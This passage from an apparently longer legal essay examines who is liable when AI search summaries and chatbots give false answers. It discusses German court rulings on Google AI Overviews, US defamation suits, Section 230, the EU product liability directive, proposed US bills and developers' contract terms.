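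LG München I found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms. The first page cited was a law firm's warning about someone else and did not mention the publishers. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the publishers proved this with an affidavit from the German publishers' and booksellers' association. Google offered no substantial evidence against it. By the time of the judgment, the system was producing a different overview, which expressly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

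The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, mainly because it contained claims that were not in the linked pages. The overview also evaluated the search results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and gave advice. In addition, Google had introduced the AI, and nobody else could influence its algorithms. The court did not need to determine whether the retriever had fetched pages about the wrong company or the model had merged two companies while reading the right pages, though an engineer would want to know.

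The court then considered whether the reasons for treating search engines leniently also applied to AI Overviews. Google can't easily discover whether a stranger's page is true, but it can compare its own summary with the source pages without contacting their authors. People also don't need an overview to use the internet, since the list of links already makes the mass of data manageable. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but they gave no evidence for this.

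They also argued that sensible users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be so, but held that whoever makes a statement remains responsible for it even if others can disprove it. It relied on German press law, under which a newspaper can be liable for a front-page statement that is complete in itself, even for readers who never turn to the article inside. The overview was complete in the same way and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

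Its last argument was that the publishers would have no adequate remedy if Google had to act only on obvious violations. Google could then leave up any false claim that took some work to disprove. The publishers could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the claims.

This is a good reason for making someone answer for an output whose cause nobody can trace. It is a weaker reason for making Google answer from the moment the overview appears, since a duty to check after a complaint would also close much of the gap. The court didn't decide whether such a duty would be enough, because the publishers had complained. Their lawyers emailed Google on February 2, 2026, and resubmitted the complaint through an online form after Google replied that it couldn't process the email. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. On February 24 Google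 asked for more information.

The court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by a German law firm, suggests that this may matter more to search companies in practice than whose statement it was. These companies would have to compare each disputed answer with its sources, even if the complaint doesn't prove the answer is false.

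### What the Munich order does and who had to prove what

The ruling is an interim injunction, a provisional order that forbids Google to repeat the claims. Each breach can cost it up to €250,000. Such an order requires no fault, so the court did not ask whether Google had been careless. The publishers only had to show that their account was credible, a lower standard than full proof. They did not receive damages, for which German law generally requires intent or negligence. The ruling therefore does not settle whether Google would have to pay for lost sales.

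For some claims, the result depended on who had the burden of proof. Google had to prove claims that could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, such as the claim that they failed to unlock paid content. It produced critical customer reviews, but the court did not accept anonymous posts on rating sites as sufficient evidence. The claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, so the publishers had to disprove it. They lost on that point because their affidavit did not cover it. They also lost on a sentence about selling subscriptions in a dubious way, because it appeared in neither overview. The court could not prohibit that sentence even if readers might have drawn the same conclusion themselves.

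The court classed the claim that the business was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion, because it mixed fact with judgement. German law protects opinions even when they are unreasonable. This opinion got less protection because it rested on the false connection with other firms. The court also gave weight to the fact that an algorithm had generated the claim, so it did not express any person's conviction.

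Google plans to appeal, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google did not explain how it would distinguish this overview from the rest.

### The perfume case in Berlin

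On June 1, 2026, LG Berlin II (2026) refused a similar request for an injunction. A company in a perfume group objected to Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions. When users asked for "scent twins" of a well-known perfume, the answers listed cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations.

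Under EU law, a company uses a trademark only if it has some control over the use and the mark is part of its own commercial communication. An online marketplace, for example, does not use a mark merely by letting a seller display it. The Berlin court held that Google had likewise only provided the technical means to present other people's content. It reasoned that a reasonably attentive user would recognise the overview as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write content of its own. The court added that this would hold even if the text did not expressly cite its sources.

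The Berlin court also found that Google had no decisive influence on the content of the answers, which depended on which published information matched the query. The Munich court had found that only Google could influence the algorithms. Both descriptions are partly right, because Google chooses the model, the ranking and the design but doesn't write the pages. The Berlin court looked for control over the particular message, while the Munich court accepted control over the system that produced it.

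The facts and the legal tests also differed:

| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | False claims about fraud | Trademarks named beside cheaper imitations |
| Legal test | Whether Google made the statement or adopted it as its own | Whether Google used the marks in its own commercial communication |
| Linked pages | Did not connect the publishers with the other firms | Compared the brands with imitations, as the answers did |
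| Other possible defendants | None for the invented connection | In principle, the sellers who made the comparisons |
| Complaint to Google | The court found that Google had not checked the text even after being told | The company expressly did not base its case on inaction after a complaint |

The perfume company's unfair competition claim also failed. The court found that the company did not compete with a search engine, and that any benefit to the sellers of imitations was a side effect. Google received no payment for naming them in the text. Advertisements for perfumes and imitations sometimes appeared above the overview, but the court did not regard them as part of it.

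SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), another law firm's commentary, argues that the two rulings do not necessarily conflict. On its reading, a provider is more likely to be liable the further a text departs from its sources. It describes every statement in the Berlin overviews as backed by a link, but the judgment mentions only numerous links, and the court would have reached the same result without express references. Grünecker sees a sharper disagreement between the rulings and leans towards the Berlin one, partly because wider liability might lead search companies to remove too much.

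The differences in the table are enough to explain why one side won in Munich and the other in Berlin, but they don't resolve the disagreement about what users understand. If the Federal Court of Justice accepted the Berlin view that users never expect Google to write anything of its own, the Munich publishers would lose one of their main arguments, though they could still point out that nobody else had made the claims.

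That court may soon get to decide. In May 2026 a higher regional court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair competition law and gave leave to appeal. Vetrugno also lists rulings from Hamburg, on a chatbot's invented statement, and from Frankfurt, and sees them all as converging with the Munich ruling. But he leaves out the Berlin ruling, and the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, dismissing the claim because the overview was not false, as PPC Land notes.

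### What the citation check can settle

The Munich court compared the overview with the pages it linked to, as an investigator would to check whether they support a claim. In court, this comparison can help decide whose statement the claim is. If no linked page contains the claim, the provider can't easily say it was only passing on someone else's words. The publishers could show this with screen captures and the pages themselves, without access to Google's logs.

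Passing the check is not a complete defence. Some of the claims that the Munich court prohibited, such as ignoring written enquiries, may have come from customer reviews. The court still held Google responsible, because the overview used the reviews to form its own statements instead of repeating them word for word. If rewording is enough to make a statement Google's own, the rule covers almost every AI Overview. If a claim must also go beyond the sources, it covers far fewer. An appeal court could uphold most of the injunction on the ground that the claims went beyond the sources, without deciding whether rewording alone is enough.

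Even the narrower rule could cover many statements, because the linked pages didn't support many of the claims in Oumi's audit of AI Overviews. Most unsupported claims harm nobody, but a company that can't point to a page that makes a damaging claim would have trouble attributing the claim to anyone else.

The check changes little for the retailer, which is responsible for both the assistant's answer and the old policy page that supports the 60 days. If the customer had instead asked Google, and an AI Overview had accurately summarised the old page, Google would have a strong argument on the Berlin view that the statement was the retailer's. On the broader Munich view, Google might be responsible for it too, although that case concerned damage to the reputation of the businesses described, not losses to readers who relied on the answer.

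### The elements of defamation in the United States

American courts have dealt with false AI statements mainly as defamation. The injured person generally has to prove that a false statement of fact about them reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm, although the law presumes harm for some kinds of statement. So attributing the statement to the company that runs the chatbot isn't enough to make the company liable.

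*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first such case to reach a judgment. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint posted online. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary falsely described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason decided the case for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds: no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he could not recover damages.

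In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware court refused on July 24, 2026 to dismiss the suit. Claims Journal notes that Judge Adams left the new legal issues for later. The ruling doesn't mean Starbuck will win. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss before losing to OpenAI, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI and now represents Google against Starbuck.

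Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, and it is seeking at least $110 million.

Defamation requires publication, which means the false statement must reach someone other than the person it is about. If Starbuck was the only person who saw Gemini's answers, he has no defamation claim, and Google has argued that he did not identify anyone the answers misled. Google's logs could show how many people saw them. Wolf River's customers could testify about what they read. In the Munich case, the publishers did not need to identify a reader, because they wanted the court to stop Google from repeating the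 claims.

OpenAI's warnings to users helped it defeat Walters's defamation claim. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. The journalist also had the real complaint and soon established that ChatGPT's summary of it was wrong. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters failed to show that the journalist had ever believed the summary. The judgment therefore offers little guidance on cases where a reader has no other source, sees the same warning and believes the answer anyway.

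A warning is also a less persuasive defence when the person harmed is not the one who read it. Wolf River never agreed to let customers read possible falsehoods about it. The customer with the coat did see the retailer's screen, so a notice that answers might be wrong would be more relevant to her claim. She could reply, following the Munich court, that a returns assistant would be little use if customers had to look up every deadline elsewhere. A specific notice, such as "Check the deadline in your order confirmation", would help the retailer more than a general one because she would know what to check and where.

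**Fault.** Public figures such as Starbuck must prove actual malice. Wolf River may need to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care, if the court treats it as a private business. Walters could prove neither. Goldman, a law professor who considered Walters's suit baseless, notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court in that case refused to hold a developer automatically liable whenever its model hallucinates. He also reads the judgment as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice.

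That would go too far as a general rule. A company may work hard to reduce errors and still know that its chatbot keeps repeating one false claim about one person. A detailed complaint, like the one from the Munich publishers, would be useful evidence that it knew. Negligence, by contrast, requires a court to compare the company's conduct with industry practice. Goldman warns that this leads to expensive disputes about which industry to look at and whether the company should have adopted newer methods. The choice between a model that guesses, like o4-mini, and a more cautious one, like GPT-5-mini, could lead to such a dispute.

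**Damage.** Walters acknowledged that he had lost nothing, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction. Wolf River's cancelled contracts are a more concrete loss, if it can show that the overview caused the cancellations. This is another but-for question, so a customer who had already decided to cancel because of price would not count.

The same output can lead to a different result in another country. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over an AI Overview that wrongly identified him as a sex offender, apparently by confusing him with another man. A First Nation cancelled his concert in December 2025 because of the overview and later apologised. In Canadian defamation law, a claimant must show that the words were damaging, referred to him and reached at least one other person. The law then presumes that the words were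 false and caused harm, and the defendant must establish a defence. MacIsaac doesn't have to prove that Google was careless, whereas Walters had to prove carelessness and could not.

### Section 230

American companies may have another defence that could end a case before a court considers these elements. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A social network is usually not liable for a user's defamatory post, even if it knows about the post and leaves it up. A search engine gets far less protection in Germany, where it must at least remove obvious violations after a complaint.

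The protection does not cover information that the service itself helped to create or develop. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that it therefore does not cover what an AI generates, because the model composes the sentence and the company that runs the model is at least partly responsible for creating it. The birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai support this view, since almost certainly no other person had provided those dates.

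A search company has a better argument for immunity when its answer stays close to a retrieved page. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because the preview text under a Google search result placed his name directly after words about indecency with a child. The name and those words came from neighbouring entries in a list of court cases. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, even though automatic shortening of the text had created the misleading impression. Google could argue that an AI Overview is a more elaborate form of the same editing.

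But the preview contained only words from the page. In the earlier *Roommates.com* case, another appeals court had held that a website helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. An AI Overview that quotes a newspaper's false accusation has a fair chance of protection under that test, but one that adds a new name to a true report about other companies has little chance. A summary that omits the word "allegedly" falls between the two. Here too, a court would have to compare the answer with its sources, claim by claim.

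Courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 covers claims that an AI invents. *Walters* did not decide the question because OpenAI won on other grounds. If a court did extend the protection to invented claims, victims would face the gap that the Munich court described. They could not sue the company that ran the AI, and there would be no original author to sue instead.

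## Who should pay when the cause cannot be proved

Jake Moffatt and the Munich publishers won without showing why the AI had made its mistake. But someone who sues for negligence or over a defective product normally has to prove a fault or defect, a loss, and a causal link between them, and she loses if the evidence leaves the court undecided. If the loss came from a false AI answer, she has to show both that the fault led to the false statement and that the statement led to the loss. She often has good evidence of the second, because she knows what she read and what she did next. The evidence of the first is in logs, documents and weights that belong to the companies she is suing.

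### Ways to ease the burden

The mildest remedy is an order to disclose evidence. In the returns case, it would let the customer's lawyer see that the old page reached the model and where it ranked. But an order cannot produce a log that nobody kept, and a copy of the model's weights would not show where the model learned a false claim.

A presumption goes further, because once the claimant proves one fact, the court assumes a second unless the defendant disproves it. For example, a court might presume that an assistant is defective if it repeats a false answer in a quarter of reruns. A presumption works best when the company can find the real explanation at a reasonable cost. When nobody can, as often happens with errors from the model's weights, the presumption only settles who loses, without showing what caused the error. It may still be fair for the company to lose, since it chose to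 sell a system it can't explain.

Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took all reasonable care, so the claimant does not need experts to argue about what a careful developer would have done. In product cases, she must still prove that there was a defect and that it caused her loss. Under joint and several liability, she does not have to divide the loss among the companies, but the rule applies only to companies the court has already found liable.

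In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so under the ordinary rules he would have recovered nothing from either. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury. If neither could, both were liable for all of it.

A similar case could arise over the 60-day answer if the logs were gone and the figure came from either the retailer's old page or the developer's training data, which the developer had carelessly failed to update after the retailer told it about the new policy. If the retailer was careless too, a court could reason as in *Summers*. Often, though, only one company was careless. A developer that trained its model on a page that was accurate at the time has done nothing wrong, so the rule would not make it pay for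 the retailer's carelessness.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug many companies had sold for use in pregnancy. Some of the women's daughters later developed cancer, and one of them, Judith Sindell, could not find out who had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

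This was reasonable because the makers all used the same formula, so a company with 20% of the sales had probably caused about 20% of the harm. Language models differ much more in how often they make errors. On SimpleQA, o4-mini made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. If two such models had equal sales, dividing liability by market share would charge each developer half, although the less accurate model would have made 79% of the errors. A court could multiply each model's sales by its error rate if it had error rates for the kind of question in dispute.

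However, few people would need this rule. The customer knows whose assistant she used, and the companies behind it supplied different parts, so their market shares are irrelevant. The rule could help a business that loses customers after several chatbots repeat the same rumour, because few of those customers will remember which chatbot they asked.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines strict liability, disclosure, presumptions and joint liability. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces continues to cover earlier ones. (The original text read "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither law until a correction in May 2026.) The date is harder to apply to cloud software, because a developer may replace the model behind an assistant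 several times a year. Under the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the articles, a system counts as newly supplied when an update changes it substantially.

Software is a product under the Directive, even if customers only use it over the internet. A digital service that the product needs for one of its functions counts as a component, so a search company's retriever probably counts as one. The injured person can claim from the manufacturer of the product and from the maker of a component whose defect made the product defective. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so a retailer with an own-brand assistant could not simply send an injured customer to the developer.

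A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, although in defamation law OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Walters's claim. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant would have to show more than that a competitor's model guesses less.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form, and under the recitals the defendant may also have to compile new documents. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.

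Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never logged the retrieved passages has no record of them to disclose. According to the recitals, the court should also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that another law requires. But the AI Act's logging duties haven't started yet and won't cover most ordinary assistants. For now, a company may be better off in court with no record than with an incriminating one, although missing records would help the claimant argue that proof is too difficult.

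That argument matters because of Article 10. The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but the court presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, and it presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

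The Directive does not define "likely". The rule clearly helps claimants in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It changes little where courts ask only whether something is more probable than not, unless "likely" can mean less than 50%.

Article 12 makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. They can't reduce what they owe the injured person by blaming a third party, such as the author of a false web page. But a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. A developer whose model followed a deployer's bad prompt would probably use this defence.

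### A wrong medical answer

These rules may not apply to a false sentence at all. On December 31, 2016, an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher under the 1985 directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Krone-Verlag* (Case C-65/20, 2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

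Suppose a health app's assistant gives the same advice and a user suffers the same injury. The company will argue that the answer is information and the app is only its medium. The new Directive gives this argument some support, because its recitals state that information is not a product and exclude the content of media files and e-books.

The user has a good reply, because a newspaper is physically the same whether its advice is right or wrong, whereas a tendency to confuse hours with minutes is a characteristic of the assistant's software. The recitals recognise that software can cause damage when it runs. They also treat the traffic data supplied to a navigation system as a possible component, even though that data is information. The 2021 ruling also rested on an older definition of "product", which covered movable things but not services, according to *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage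 Is Not Covered*, a commentary on the case. The new definition expressly adds software.

Her argument is strongest if the assistant invented the figure or misread a correct source. If it quoted the newspaper accurately, the mistake was in the information, and the app is in much the same position as the newspaper was. Comparing the answer with its sources could therefore decide this case too. The Court could not yet have ruled on this, because the new Directive does not yet apply to any product.

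If the court accepts that an app can be defective because of its answers, the user's claim becomes much easier. Suppose the log shows that the correct passage reached the model, and an expert who reruns the question 200 times gets the answer "hours" 12 times. The user doesn't have to find out why, since her claim against the app's manufacturer concerns the product as a whole. She can argue that nobody expects a medical app to give a harmful treatment time in 6% of its answers to a simple question. The manufacturer is excused if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that would be hard to argue because language models are well known for such mistakes.

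Leaving horseradish on the skin for three hours typically injures it, so the court would probably presume the causal link. The company could rebut that presumption by proving that she had followed the newspaper instead. To recover from the model's developer as well, she would have to show that the model itself was defective, though she might be able to rely on Article 10 for that too.

### A false accusation

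Suppose an AI search summary states that a plumber has a conviction for stealing from customers, and half of his customers cancel. The Directive compensates people for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It does not cover lost income or a damaged reputation by themselves, so the plumber has no claim under it even if he can prove from the logs exactly what went wrong. If the accusation caused a medically recognised depression, that would count as personal injury, and he could claim the income he lost because of the illness, but not the income he lost because of the cancellations. The customer with the coat has no claim under the Directive either, because she lost only money.

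In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could also have helped with such losses. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, which can cover losses that the product rules leave out. The claimant would have had to prove that a company had breached a duty, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the damage. Under certain conditions, the court would then have presumed the causal link between the breach and the output, which investigators often fail to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

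The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, objected that a fault-based system would make it much harder for claimants to bring cases and provide evidence. It wanted strict liability for providers of general-purpose AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The plumber now depends on national law, which may favor claimants, as it did in Munich, where Google had to prove that the most damaging claims were true.

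### Proposals in the United States

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. But lawsuits are a weak incentive if nobody knows who would lose them. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on who must pay or how careful a developer has to be.

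The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would answer part of this question. It treats AI systems as products and counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so both the plumber and the customer could in principle use it. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and also for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if it had taken all possible care. The choice of training data counts as part of the design.

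The claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. But a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the incident was of a kind that usually results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. This rule seems well suited to errors that nobody can trace, though a court would first have to decide whether an ordinary error rate is itself a defect, because language models make some false statements even when they work as well as their makers can manage. The bill's findings also state that it does not implicate "expressive speech", and a developer would no doubt cite this against any claim about false words.

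Courts would often dismiss deployers from the case. If the developer is a party and can pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that has neither substantially modified the system nor deliberately misused it. The deployer takes the developer's place only if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach. In the returns case, leaving an old page in the document store is hardly a modification or a deliberate misuse of the model, so the court could dismiss the retailer even though its page was the main cause. The customer might reply that the AI system is the whole assistant, and that the retailer is also a developer because it designed the assistant.

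If both companies contributed to the harm, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable" for the portion its own conduct caused. This is confusing because joint and several liability is usually meant to spare the injured person from proving those portions.

The draft SAFE AI Act is mainly about safety checks on the most powerful models. When its three sponsors published an outline in November 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs) described civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but did not mention private lawsuits. The discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would similarly make it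 easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

These drafts are mostly a response to AI agents that do damage, for example by breaking into another company's computers. The plumber is a third party, but a court might not regard a sentence in a search summary as an action against him. The customer who asked about her coat was using the assistant, so she may not count as a third party.

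Other drafts would impose a duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would apply it to both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Another Senate draft would combine such a duty with a rule overriding state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care alone doesn't help a claimant who cannot prove the cause, because she must still show that a breach led to her loss. None of these federal proposals is law, and any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

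### Who should bear the loss

If the law does nothing when the cause cannot be proved, the injured person bears the loss. People who think someone else should bear it disagree about who should.

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, which would make the deployer liable. A company is responsible for what its human writers publish and for the contracts its staff sign. If it could escape that responsibility by using AI, it would have a reason to replace people with machines that were cheaper and free of liability. Holding the deployer liable also means the injured person always knows whom to sue.

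The comparison with employees is weaker than it seems. Doctors are liable only for wrong answers that a competent doctor would have avoided. If courts treated a medical chatbot the same way, the patient would still have to prove that it fell below a standard of competence, and nobody has settled what that standard is. A small shop also can't retrain a rented model the way an employer can retrain staff, but it can choose another model, restrict the questions the assistant answers, or do without an assistant.

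Schneier and Sanders think it would be fine if liability made some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. They probably overestimate how many false summaries Google produces. They multiply its five trillion searches a year by an error rate of 10% to get 16,000 false summaries per second. They assume that every search produces a summary, and the 10% appears to come from tests such as Oumi's, which used deliberately hard questions.

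A model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) drafted for US states would make the developer of a frontier model its manufacturer, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The reasoning is that liability should fall on those who can test the model and make it safer. One improvement by the developer can also prevent errors for thousands of deployers.

But the developer can't see the retailer's old page. If it had to pay for every deployer's neglected files, it would charge careful shops more to cover the careless ones. The Future of Life Institute proposes to avoid this by making developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with shares that reflect their actual contributions to the harm. The injured person would no longer have to prove those contributions, but the companies would still have to argue about them. The institute has also drafted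 a stricter bill under which claimants would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but it covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help someone with a burnt ankle.

One proposal is that **whoever can prevent the error most cheaply** should pay. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed this for accidents in general in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose false deadlines cost a shop's customers $10,000 a year. At the rates in the returns case, removing old pages would prevent 98% of the false answers, and a model that took dates into account would prevent 44%. If the shop can check its pages for $500 a year, the net saving is $9,300. If a better model costs the developer $1 million a year but serves 10,000 shops, it costs $100 per shop and the net saving is $4,300, so the shop should bear the loss. If the shop had so many pages that checking them cost $6,000, its net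 saving would fall to $3,800, and the developer should bear the loss instead.

Deciding who should pay seems to require knowing what caused the false statement, which cannot be proved in these cases. A legislature could avoid this problem by deciding in advance who is liable for each class of answer. Deployers might be liable for statements about their own prices and policies, and developers for what a model generates from its training rather than from retrieved documents. Such a rule would sometimes make the wrong company pay, but everyone would know beforehand who had to take precautions.

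Companies could also pay into an insurance pool that compensates people who show that an AI's false answer harmed them, without requiring proof of which part failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) treats quick relief for victims as a separate aim from assigning blame and deterring misconduct. As a precedent, some EU countries have schemes that pay for harm from drugs that were not defective. The Directive also allows countries to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

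A pool would suit the user with the burnt ankle better than the plumber, who also needs the false claim removed. If every company paid the same, each would have less incentive to prevent errors. Contributions could rise with a company's error rate, but someone would have to measure that rate on questions like the ones people actually ask.

Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that a patchwork of liability rules discourages investment and leaves professionals unsure of their responsibilities. Her RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models, while doctors, lawyers and engineers would keep their usual duties, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. This could work for a doctor trained to check a suggested dose, but a patient using an app alone has no such professional to rely on or sue.

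An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports would also protect developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they publish safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. Its thresholds include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), so it would not affect most disputes about false answers.

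A milder way to limit liability is "managed responsibility", which Grünecker reads recent EU guidance as favouring. Companies must investigate complaints and correct mistakes, but they are not liable as publishers from the start. This would spare search companies from paying for errors they had no reason to suspect, but the first victim would still bear the loss. Ashley MacIsaac's concert, for example, was cancelled before he could have complained about the overview, which he may never have seen.

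## Settling the cost among developer, deployer and user

Suppose the retailer accepts that the 60-day answer was its own statement, as the tribunal held in *Moffatt*, and refunds the customer's $200. It now wants the search company and the model's developer to contribute. Under the Shapley shares from the test runs, the search company would owe it $68 and the developer $34. But its contracts with them may leave it to pay the full $200.

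### What two developers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that build products on its models, do not warrant that outputs are accurate. These businesses must judge for themselves whether the outputs suit their purpose, and must tell their own users to check factual claims before relying on them. A retailer that showed no such notice has broken its contract with Anthropic, even if the notice would not have protected it against the woman with the coat.

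If Anthropic is liable to the retailer anyway, it pays no more than the fees the retailer paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or goodwill. Suppose the false deadline led to 1,000 refunds of $200 each. The developer's share would be $34,000, but a retailer that had paid $12,000 for the model that year could recover no more than that.

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. If the assistant copied a rival shop's text and the rival sued for copyright infringement, Anthropic would defend the retailer and pay the judgment. The retailer would have to pay for its own defense and any judgment if the rival sued because the assistant had falsely accused it of fraud.

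The retailer also indemnifies Anthropic against claims related to data the retailer supplied. So if the customer sued Anthropic directly, the retailer might have to pay for Anthropic's defence, because the retailer's old page was part of the input. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities. The retailer could refuse to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's violation of the law, and the two would probably argue about whether carelessness counts as a violation.

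OpenAI's terms are similar. The May 2025 version of its services agreement made customers solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs and required them to cover claims related to the applications they built. It also capped OpenAI's liability at 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI warranted that its services would materially match their documentation. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, a revised agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and still has a 12-month cap. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also limit the indemnity for outputs to intellectual property. A customer loses that protection if it disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features.

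Developers have a fair reason for such terms, since an answer that costs a fraction of a cent can cause a loss of millions. But the same terms protect a developer that knows its model ignores dates. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. Courts in some countries, including England and Germany, can also strike out unfair exclusions in standard contracts between businesses. These clauses do not bind the injured person, who never signed them.

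### What the retailer would have to prove

In most common-law countries, a company that has compensated someone can claim a contribution only from a party that was also liable to that person for the same loss. This right helps when several companies are jointly and severally liable for an injury. It is of little use in the returns case, because the developer had no contract with the customer, and courts seldom hold a company liable in negligence for a stranger's purely financial losses.

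The retailer must therefore rely on its contracts. It has to show that the supplier broke a promise, that this led to the false answer, and that the contract allows recovery of this kind of loss. It should also be able to show that it had to pay the customer, or at least that the settlement was reasonable.

If the search company had promised to rank the newest version of a policy first, the retailer would have a good case. The old page ranked first in the log, and correcting the ranking prevented most of the false answers in the reruns. A warranty like OpenAI's would help if the retailer had marked the page as expired and a documented filter had let it through, but the retailer never marked the page, so the filter did not fail. The developer's model ignored the dates, but the developer never promised that the model would use them, so the developer would probably pay nothing.

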